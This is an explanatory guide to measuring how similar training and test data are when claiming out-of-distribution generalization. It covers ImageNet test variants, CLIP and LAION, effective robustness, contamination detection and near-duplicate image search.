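# How to define and measure train–test similarity for claims about out-of-distribution generalization

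## Why "out of distribution" has to be measured

Researchers train a machine-learning model on one collection of data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set. In the standard setup, they might collect labelled photographs, set aside a random portion for testing, and train the model on the rest. Accuracy on the test photographs is then a fair estimate of how the model will do on more photographs of the same kind, but a much poorer guide to how it will do on drawings or on photographs from another camera or country. Such a change between training and test data is a distribution shift, where "distribution" means the notional source of the data, with its particular mix of subjects, styles and conditions. Test data that differ from the training data in some stated respect are out of distribution (OOD), and a model that does well on them generalizes out of distribution.

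"Out of distribution" (OOD) describes a relation between training data and test data. Pencil sketches are OOD for a model trained on photographs but not for one trained on sketches. For some years, image researchers could call a test set OOD without naming the training set, because so many of them trained on the same photographs. That no longer works for models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web.

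### ImageNet and the test sets built against it

The shared photographs came from ImageNet. ImageNet is a large repository of labelled images, but a model "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained on a smaller benchmark from 2012, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition behind this benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, including more than 100 dog breeds. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) counts over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Most published accuracies are measured on the validation images, often called ImageNet-Val.

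Between 2019 and 2020 several groups published further test sets with ImageNet's classes, each meant to differ from ImageNet in its own way.

- **ImageNet-Sketch** differs in style. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected images that look hand-drawn, matching the validation set in categories and scale.
- **ImageNet-R** differs in style too, but more broadly. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, deliberately did the opposite. Their 30,000 images show 200 of the classes as cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and other renditions.
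- **ImageNet-A** differs in difficulty. It holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, which *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced as images that classifiers get wrong. Its makers ran a ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, over a large pool of photographs and kept ones that it misclassified.
- **ObjectNet** differs in how the objects stand before the camera. Its images come from crowd workers, with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
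- **ImageNet-V2** hardly differs by design. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a fresh test set whose makers followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14%, as Hendrycks and colleagues report.

Even with ImageNet as the reference, researchers disagree about which of these sets are OOD. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts ImageNet-V2 as a distribution shift, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it as in-distribution. ImageNet-A is hard to classify for a different reason. Its creators chose images that a model misclassified, rather than images with a visual property that one could look for in a training set. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are the clearest cases, because a person can see and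 name how their images differ from ImageNet's.

### How CLIP classifies an image

In 2021 the company OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. It works like an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the usual way to compare two arrows *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

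$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This value, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A batch of *N* pairs allows *N* × *N* matchings of an image with a text, of which *N* are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the *N* real pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* false ones.

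To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP embeds the picture as *u* and the texts as *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid \text{image})=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(u,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here τ is a number learned in training, and Radford and colleagues capped the factor 1/τ at 100. Suppose the factor is 100, the only classes are dog and cat, and a picture scores 0.30 against the dog text and 0.27 against the cat text. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 by 100 gives 3, so the odds in favor of "dog" are *e*³, or about 20 to 1, and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of about 95%.

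Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because it uses none of the benchmark's own labelled training images. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50. However, CLIP's 400 million training images may still have included pictures similar to those in ImageNet.

Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI did not release the data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications use the open LAION datasets instead. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built the first large one, *LAION-400M*, by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description that a page's code attaches to an image. They computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its text and dropped every pair below 0.3, which left 413 million pairs. They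 also published the embeddings and search indices, so others can look up the images nearest to a given picture. The 0.3 rule tests only whether a caption fits its image, so a drawing captioned "drawing of a dog" can pass as easily as a photograph.

### What a web crawl does to the comparison

Sketches are rare in ImageNet largely because its makers told annotators to leave drawings out. LAION-400M had no such rule. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) point out that there is "no guarantee" that test sets built to be unlike ImageNet are also unlike LAION-400M. Of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, they found near-duplicates of 1,553 (about 3%) in LAION-400M and of 18 in ImageNet's training set.

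Copies are a smaller problem than the number of renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics) in web data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and ran it on a version of LAION-400M with internal duplicates removed (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). With a strict threshold, meant to give a lower bound, it labelled 7.9% of the images as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. That 7.9% is about 16 million images, roughly twelve times the size of ImageNet's entire training set.

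Hendrycks and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2020. Extra training on a larger ImageNet collection, with about ten times as many labelled images, reduced the error rate on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Extra training on a billion Instagram images could help, but they declined to credit the method because Instagram includes renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

Researchers also can't assume that a web crawl contains a bit of everything. CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Radford and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels did better. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images resembling the digits. They called it a "naive assumption" that a large and varied training set makes all data in-distribution. Researchers therefore can't tell from a test set's label whether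 it is out of distribution for a web-trained model. They have to compare the test set with that model's training set.

### Reading the accuracy line

Accuracy figures cannot replace examining the training data. In the comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.21% on ImageNet-Val and 27.58% on ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 62.94% on ImageNet-Val and 49.39% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model is weaker on photographs but far stronger on sketches, which looks like better generalization.

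The standard way to put a number on this impression is effective robustness. Taori and colleagues introduced it because a better model usually does better everywhere, on standard and shifted test sets alike. Their illustration has one model that falls from 80% on the standard set to 75% on the shifted set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy under the shift, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. After a logit transform, which replaces an accuracy *p* by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the points lie close to a straight line on several of the shifts. The line gives an expected shifted accuracy β for every standard accuracy, and effective robustness is the distance from it:

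$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

An ordinary model has a ρ near zero. For ImageNet-Sketch, the line from Mayilvahanan and colleagues gives an expected accuracy of roughly 14% for a model that scores 68.34% on ImageNet-Val. The CLIP model above scores 62.94% on ImageNet-Val, and since the line slopes upward, its expected accuracy on sketches is below 14%. It reached 49.39%, so its effective robustness is more than 35 percentage points.

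That gap is very large, but the formula doesn't identify its cause. The line is based on models trained on ImageNet's photographs, and ρ uses only the tested model's two accuracies. A model trained on millions of sketches could therefore have the same ρ as one that learned to recognize sketches from photographs alone. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP shrinks the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, and named its large and diverse training data as one possible cause. A large amount of training data is probably not enough by itself to make a model robust. Taori and colleagues tested two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, and on their dataset shifts one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other of −0.23.

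### One sketch of a dog and four neighbours

Whether training data counts as "similar" to test data depends on what one is worried about. For example, if a test image is a pencil sketch of a dog, the training set might contain the same file, a cropped copy of it, a different sketch of a dog, or a sketch of a cat.

If the training data contains the same file, the model may have learned the picture together with a caption that names the animal, so a correct answer may be just recall. The cropped copy raises the same worry, but a byte-by-byte comparison would miss it. Near-duplicate similarity covers both cases. It is a yes-or-no measure of whether a training item is the test image, allowing for small edits such as a crop, a resize or recompression.

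The different dog sketch is not a copy, but it shows the same kind of animal in a similar style. Perceptual similarity is a graded score for how alike two images look to people, in content and style. Researchers commonly compute it as the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings. The different dog sketch should score high, the cat sketch lower, and a photograph of a lighthouse lower still.

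Nearest-neighbour similarity is the highest such score between the test image *t* and any item *x* in the training set *D*:

$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\, s(t,x)$$

The value is 1 when all four images are present, because one file is identical to the test image. Without that file, the crop sets the value, and if the crop is also missing, the other dog sketch probably does. After that the order is not obvious, because a sketch of a cat shares the test image's style and a photograph of a dog shares its subject. Which scores higher depends on the encoder that produces the embeddings.

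Domain-level similarity depends on whether the training set as a whole contains items from the test image's domain, here sketches, whatever they show, so the cat sketch counts too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) use the term sample contamination for the presence of duplicates or near-duplicates of particular test items, such as the file and its crop. They use domain contamination for the presence of other items from the test domain, such as the other dog sketch and the cat sketch, which remain after every copy is removed. CLIP keeps most of its accuracy on sketches when researchers remove only the most similar images from its training set, but loses much more when they train it on photographs alone.

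A model that recognises the sketched dog after training on the cat sketch and on photographs of dogs must still combine a style from one place with a subject from another. The 2023 paper left open whether CLIP can do this. It is a smaller feat than recognising a sketched dog after training only on photographs, which is what the ImageNet test sets were originally built to test.

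## Stating the claim and listing the training data

"CLIP generalizes to sketches" can mean that CLIP did not simply recall the test images, or that it learned to recognize sketches without ever seeing one. If the training data contained a million other sketches, the first claim could still be true, but the second would be false. Researchers should therefore write down the claim before measuring anything, and make it specific enough that a similarity measurement could refute it. They also need a list of all the data that influenced the model, because a similarity score covers only the data they searched.

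### Four claims and how to measure them

| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is not memorized | Near-duplicates of test items in the training data | Many near-duplicates, and clearly lower accuracy on the test items that have none |
| The model generalizes further than one trained on the reference set | Nearest-neighbour similarity of the test items to the training data, compared with their similarity to the reference set | Training data that are closer to the test items than the reference set is |
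| The model handles an unseen style | Presence of the whole domain | Training items in that style, whatever they show |
| The model combines a known style with a known class | Presence of each class–style pair | Training items that show the tested class in the tested style |

The number of copies limits how much memorization can explain. Only about 3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M. Even if CLIP recognized all of these only because it had memorized the copies, memorization would account for about 3 of CLIP's more than 35 points of effective robustness, unless the search missed a great many copies.

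The claim about generalizing further is a comparison between two models, so it needs a comparison between two training sets. The reference training set is the one against which the test set was designed to be OOD, usually ImageNet. For each test image *t*, researchers check whether

$$s(t, D_{\text{web}}) > s(t, D_{\text{ref}})$$

where *s* is the nearest-neighbour similarity. In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M is closer overall than ImageNet to both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while ImageNet is closer to its own validation images. CLIP therefore had an advantage on the sketches that the ImageNet models lacked. That doesn't prove the closer images caused its higher accuracy, but it does mean that the accuracies alone can't support the claim.

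An unseen style is a stricter requirement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) estimated that renditions could make up as much as 13.86% of deduplicated LAION data. A model trained on a random sample of such data has seen renditions, so its accuracy on ImageNet-R can't show that it handles an unseen style.

It may still show that the model can combine what it has seen. Suppose a training set has photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes but sketches of only 900. Sketches of the other 100 classes would then test whether the model can combine a known style with a known class. To find those 100, researchers have to count the training images for each pair of class and style, because the total number of sketches doesn't show which classes have none. Few web images have reliable labels for both, so this is the most laborious of the four measurements.

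Some published claims use "OOD" to mean something other than dissimilarity from the training data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI team, 2026) reports that a method for selecting and generating training data raised vision-language models' average accuracy on nine OOD benchmarks from 52.2% to 59.4%. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. By "OOD" the team meant that they had not used those benchmarks to shape their data, even where the benchmarks test similar skills. This definition is clear and guards against tuning the data to the test. However, a benchmark could meet it while closely resembling the training images, so the result is not evidence that the model handles unfamiliar images. One of the nine, BLINK, includes questions about several images at once, whereas the team trained only on single images, a difference that could be checked in the training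 data.

### Absent from the training data, or only rare

Test data can also be OOD without containing anything new. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs. In the training data, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and in the test data the proportions are reversed. A model that relied on the setting will do badly, although the training data included cats outdoors and dogs indoors. If instead all the training photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night, the test data would contain a condition that was absent from training.

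A distribution's support is the set of inputs it could reasonably produce. The reversed cats and dogs are in-support, because the training distribution could have produced each of those photographs, only less often. The night photographs are out-of-support. Density is how likely the distribution is to produce a given input, so a rare input has low density but is still in the support.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this distinction to explain when pretraining helps. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular task. They prove a result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace *W*, meaning that some directions of variation never occur in them. If the training loss has a minimum and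 the learning rate is suitable, training ends at the weights

$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to *W*. Training doesn't change this part because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and every such combination lies in *W*.

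For example, suppose each input is two numbers, and the second is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. If pretraining set the second weight to 2, it will still be 2 after fine-tuning. That weight has no effect on inputs whose second number is 0, but it adds 2 to the score of an input whose second number is 1. Pretraining therefore changes the model's behavior only on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data.

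Experiments on image networks, which are far more complicated, gave a similar pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet. In one of the two in-support versions, a color tint that was correlated with particular classes in training became random at test time. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. The two out-of-support versions had tints or upside-down images that appeared only at test time. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support shifts.

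The distinction between rare and absent examples was less clear. In the main tint experiment, half of the training images had a random tint, so the training data contained plenty of evidence that color did not always indicate class. When the researchers cut that share to 10%, pretraining began to help. They suggest that a pretrained model may learn better from a few examples, which would make a very rare item behave somewhat like a missing one.

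They also tried to divide real test sets into in-support and out-of-support images. For this they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of the test set, and used its output to estimate how much likelier each test image *x* was under ImageNet:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)}=\frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}$$

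The last fraction corrects for the number of images from each source. With equal numbers, an image that the classifier gives a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The researchers put images with a ratio below 0.2 in the out-of-support group. That group included 50,727 ImageNet-Sketch images, leaving only 162 in-support. It also included 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images, although the researchers found the two groups hard to tell apart by eye.

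This ratio measures relative density, so it is a poor test of whether something is absent from web data. Suppose 8% of a training set are renditions and a test set consists entirely of similar renditions. Each test image would have a ratio of about 0.08 and count as out-of-support, even if the training set held millions of renditions. Researchers who claim that a style was absent should therefore report how many items they found as well as the share.

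A claim about "support" also has to name the dataset that defines it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the fine-tuning data. They describe pretraining as helping models extrapolate, and in one experiment they fine-tuned CLIP to recognize blond hair using 64 pictures, all of women. The resulting model did better on men than models trained from scratch on such pictures. Men were outside the support of the fine-tuning data, but CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included many of them. Sketches, which they used in other experiments, were also outside that support but almost certainly in the pretraining data of some of the models, which had been trained on two billion image–text pairs. The results show that pretraining helps where the fine-tuning data have a gap, but not whether the model extrapolated or pretraining had already filled the gap.

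### What belongs on the list

A list of training data should therefore go back to the first dataset that any part of the model learned from. The DatologyAI team's models are a good example of how many layers there can be. The team trained on about 10 million single-image examples from an open collection called MAmmoTH-VL, which they filtered, rebalanced and supplemented. But they started from an existing image encoder, SigLIP2, and an existing language model, Qwen3. A full list for such a model would have at least these entries:

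- **Pretraining data**, separately for the image encoder and the language model. The team removed benchmark items from their own training data, but that could not undo what the two existing networks had already learned.
- **Fine-tuning data**, including examples of instructions and answers. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) adds deployment data, if the developer trained on material collected while people used the model.
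- **Synthetic data**, together with the models that produced them. Other models had rewritten many of the annotations in MAmmoTH-VL into longer answers, so their training data had some influence too.
- **Data behind filters and teachers.** A filter decides which items to keep, and a teacher is a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate.

A filter can change how common sketches are in the training data, but it can't add any. LAION-400M's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep, so OpenAI's undisclosed images influenced which pairs ended up in an otherwise open dataset. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, warns that quality filters can favor text resembling benchmarks and so increase contamination. A teacher can pass on more than a filter can. If it has learned from sketches, a student trained to match its embeddings of photographs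 may pick up some of that knowledge, even though a search of the student's images would find no sketches.

Test sets from other benchmarks also belong on the list. The *Gaperon* developers deliberately trained on the test sets of many benchmarks, then tested the models on four they had left out. Accuracy on one of these, a set of healthcare questions called CareQA, rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%. Scores on the other three changed much less. Leaked test data can apparently raise a model's score on a benchmark even when none of that benchmark's own questions leaked.

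Even with a complete list, some of the data may be gone. LAION-400M consists of links to images, and links break. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million images for their 2023 study, about 6% fewer than the original 400 million. The missing images matter when studying a model that someone else trained on the fuller set. The nearest neighbour of a test image may be among them, so any nearest-neighbour similarity computed from an incomplete copy is a lower bound. Conclusions about models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves on the downloaded images aren't affected. If the links broke at random and each duplicated test sketch had just one copy, the full dataset would contain duplicates of about 95 more sketches than the 1,553 they found. Links probably don't break at random, though, since a whole website can disappear at once.

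### When the training data are closed

Outsiders can't search the training data of many leading models, but they can search a proxy corpus, which is a public dataset collected in a similar way. For example, researchers might search LAION-400M to learn what OpenAI's CLIP was probably trained on. If LAION-400M contains millions of renditions, such as sketches, it is hard to believe that CLIP was trained on none. If a particular image is missing from LAION-400M, CLIP may still have been trained on it, because two crawls can differ in any single item. A proxy is therefore more useful for judging whether a domain was present than for ruling out copies.

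Other methods look for traces of the data in the model's behavior. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities or losses to guess whether it trained on an item, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that it often gives weak signals for modern language models. Another method is to ask the model to reproduce test questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) points out that some closed models have filters that stop them from repeating training text, so a failure to reproduce a question doesn't show that the question was absent from the training data. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collected reported cases in a shared database, describes results from different methods as "hardly comparable".

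**Test items made after the training cutoff** work well against verbatim copying, because a model can't have trained on something that didn't exist. This requires that the cutoff date is right and covers fine-tuning too. The method works only once, however. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) notes that new test data stop being unknown as soon as researchers send them to a closed model. New items can also be of a very familiar kind. A dog sketch drawn yesterday may look like thousands of older ones, so its date doesn't show whether the style was unseen.

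Researchers also compare accuracy on items from before and after the cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and gave them to eight models. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher after the cutoff. But when they blanked out words in paper abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models in one comparison. Rewriting a set of programming problems without changing their solutions also removed a clear drop that earlier work had reported.

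The rewritten questions may still have been contaminated. Zhang and colleagues checked this on OLMo2, a language model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions written by a language model. OLMo2 had trained on the papers in both cases, but its answers to the model-written questions showed much less evidence of it. A drop in performance on newer questions is not conclusive either, because they may be harder or depend on facts that the model had no chance to learn.

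### Changing the picture and the answer

**Semantic perturbation** avoids the problem of dates by changing the test item. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a version for vision-language models in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. In one example, a street photograph comes with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" and three possible answers. They redraw the photograph so that the sign shows 45 instead of 35. A model that reads the sign should give the new answer, while one that memorized the photograph with its question is likely to give the old one.

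They produce each altered item as follows:

1. They pick a different answer option at random and make it the correct one.
2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, writes a detailed description of an image in which that answer would be true.
3. An image generator draws the new picture from the description, guided by the outlines of the original so that the layout stays the same.
4. People discard any picture that doesn't allow a clear answer.

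This left 440 of the 765 items in a benchmark called RealWorldQA and 495 of the 1,500 in another called MMStar. (The paper also gives 478 for MMStar, but its percentages fit 495.)

To find out whether the test works, Park and colleagues contaminated two open models on purpose by fine-tuning them on the benchmark itself. They did this for one to three epochs, or passes through the data. They used both standard fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small number of added weights. The results on MMStar were as follows:

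| Model and training on the benchmark | Original items (%) | Altered items (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, 1 epoch | 52.53 | 44.24 | −8.29 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.34 | 38.18 | −16.16 |
| LLaVA, standard, 1 epoch | 41.82 | 33.33 | −8.49 |
| LLaVA, standard, 3 epochs | 50.71 | 36.97 | −13.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
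| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, 1 epoch | 78.38 | 71.31 | −7.07 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, 3 epochs | 95.96 | 63.64 | −32.32 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard, 1 epoch | 89.90 | 60.40 | −29.50 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard, 3 epochs | 98.99 | 55.96 | −43.03 |

Both clean models did better on the altered items than on the originals, while every contaminated model did worse. An older method, which replaces the wrong answer options with obviously irrelevant ones, failed to flag any of the contaminated LLaVA models. The new test also worked when the researchers trained on reworded questions, with accuracy on RealWorldQA falling by 2.7 to 20.2 points between the original and altered items. The effect also appeared with real photographs instead of generated pictures. On pairs of photographs that call for different answers, one contaminated model scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on their counterparts.

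The contamination in these tests was heavy, and there is weaker evidence that a leak during pretraining can be detected. To imitate one, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA for one epoch. Its accuracy was 51.82% on the original items and 50.00% on the altered ones, which they counted as a detection. On 440 items, that is a difference of eight answers, which could easily be chance. The leak also did not raise accuracy on the original items, since the clean model scored 52.05%. A real web crawl would mix the test items with far more data.

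A model can also pass the test despite some memorization. The test flags a model only if its accuracy drops, but the altered MMStar items were so much easier that clean LLaVA gained more than 31 points. If memorization reduced a similar model's gain by 20 points, the model would still gain more than 11 and look clean. Developers of closed models could make such memorization easier to detect by publishing results for a version they know to be clean, which outsiders rarely have.

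The method also works only for questions whose answer depends on the image, and it tests only whether a score reflects memorization. A model that has seen a million street photographs should do well on both the original and the redrawn street, even if it would fail on a sketch of a street. For a closed model, researchers can build a reasonable case against memorization by combining new test items with altered ones. This does not show that a style or a class–style pair was missing from training, so they should not claim that it was.

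## Finding near-duplicate images

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for copies of the test images. Comparing every image in ImageNet-Sketch with each of the 377 million LAION images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded would take about 19 trillion comparisons, too many to do pixel by pixel. Programs therefore reduce each image to a short fingerprint and compare the fingerprints. The type of fingerprint determines which edited copies a search finds and which unrelated images it wrongly reports as copies.

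### File hashes and perceptual hashes

A file hash, such as SHA-256, is a number computed from all the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. A program can store the hash of every training file in a table and look up each test file's hash. This is fast, but it finds only exact copies. Renaming a file doesn't affect its hash, but resizing the picture or saving it again as a JPEG changes the bytes and produces an unrelated hash. Websites often do both, so a file hash probably misses many of the copies in a web crawl.

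A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like, so small changes to the file have little or no effect on it. The usual version of pHash, a common perceptual hash, produces 64 bits as follows:

1. The program shrinks the image to 32 × 32 pixels and removes the color.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad changes from light to dark, and others are fine detail.
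3. It keeps the 64 numbers that give the strength of the broadest patterns.
4. It finds the median of these numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the rest.

The program compares two images by counting the bits that differ. Resizing and recompression mostly affect fine detail, which pHash discards. Doubling the contrast doubles all 64 numbers and their median, so it changes no bits unless some pixels reach pure black or white. A large crop or a mirror flip changes many bits because it moves the light and dark areas. pHash can also wrongly match different pictures with the same rough layout, such as two dark objects centered on white backgrounds, which is common in sketches.

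The Keye Team at the video company Kuaishou used pHash to remove benchmark images from the pretraining data of a vision-language model, as they describe in *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025). They treated each hash as the set of positions that hold a 1, and used a technique called minHash to find candidate pairs quickly. They then counted a pair as duplicates if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.95:

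$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The team says that the check identifies partial crops and local edits, but the threshold looks too strict for that. If they split the bits at the median, as is usual, every hash has 32 ones. Two hashes that share 31 of them have a Jaccard similarity of 31/33, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold, so only identical hashes would pass.

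### Embeddings that recognize copies

Crops and overlays require a different kind of fingerprint. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi et al., 2022) introduces SSCD, a network trained on versions of each image that have been cropped, recolored, blurred or overlaid with text. Training pulls the embeddings of versions of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart, even if the images show the same subject. SSCD should therefore give a high similarity score to a dog sketch and its cropped copy, but a low score to two separate sketches of the same breed.

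SSCD's training also spreads the embeddings evenly through the space. According to *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), this makes distances more comparable between regions of the space. A single threshold can then work for many kinds of images, although researchers still have to choose it, preferably using labelled pairs. SSCD can miss a copy if the crop is very small or the edit is unlike those in its training. It can also wrongly match images that share most of their content without being copies, such as two charts made from the same template or neighboring frames of a video.

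Researchers can also embed images with a general encoder, such as CLIP, and count two images as near-duplicates only if their embeddings are very close. A resized or lightly cropped copy usually has an embedding close to the original's. However, CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so two similar drawings of the same dog breed may also have close embeddings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched for duplicates this way in 2023, using CLIP ViT-B/16+ and a maximum distance of 0.05. They call the matches both "near duplicates" and "semantic duplicates", and some may be different pictures with nearly the same content.

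A threshold like this needs a precise definition. If "distance" means one minus the cosine similarity, as is common in this kind of search, a distance of 0.05 is a cosine similarity of 0.95. But if it means the straight-line distance between two embeddings of length 1, then

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

and a distance of 0.05 is a cosine similarity of about 0.999, which is far stricter.

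### How many copies the searches found

Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the test images that had at least one match in each training set:

| Test set | Images | Matched in ImageNet's training set | Matched in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.05%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (0.99%) |
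| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) | 5 (0.07%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.10%) | 24 (0.24%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION-400M contains far more copies of the sketches than ImageNet's training set does, but ImageNet's training set contains more copies of the standard validation images. Copies therefore also give a model trained on ImageNet an advantage, on the test set that researchers use as the baseline for effective robustness. ObjectNet has no matches in either training set, probably because its makers had crowd workers take new photographs rather than collecting existing ones from the web.

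Duplicates were a problem before web-scale training. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two popular collections of tiny labelled photographs, had duplicates in the corresponding training set. When they replaced these test images with new ones, the models they tested became less accurate, but their ranking stayed much the same.

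The overlap can be much larger when two datasets draw on similar sources. In *ViCLIP-OT*, Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026) trained a model to match images with Vietnamese captions. They trained it on UIT-OpenViIC, most of whose images came from Google and Bing searches in Vietnamese, and planned to test it on KTVIC, a separate dataset of daily life in Vietnam. Using SSCD with a threshold of 0.8, they found that 401 of KTVIC's 558 test images (72%) and 2,464 of its 3,769 training images matched images in UIT-OpenViIC's training set. They removed these images from KTVIC and used the remaining 1,462 as the test set.

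A threshold of 0.8 is looser than the 0.95 that Wiedmann and colleagues used with SSCD, so some of the KTVIC matches may be false. But the same search found no matches for the 3,600 images in another test set, Crossmodal-3600, which suggests the threshold doesn't flag ordinary photographs at random. This is only a partial check, because the Crossmodal-3600 photographs come from many countries and have less in common with the training images.

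In 2021, Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. They built a duplicate detector and chose a threshold for each of 35 datasets after inspecting its matches by eye. In the median dataset, 2.2% of test images had copies. They compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on only the images without copies. The largest difference was 0.6 percentage points, on a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had copies.

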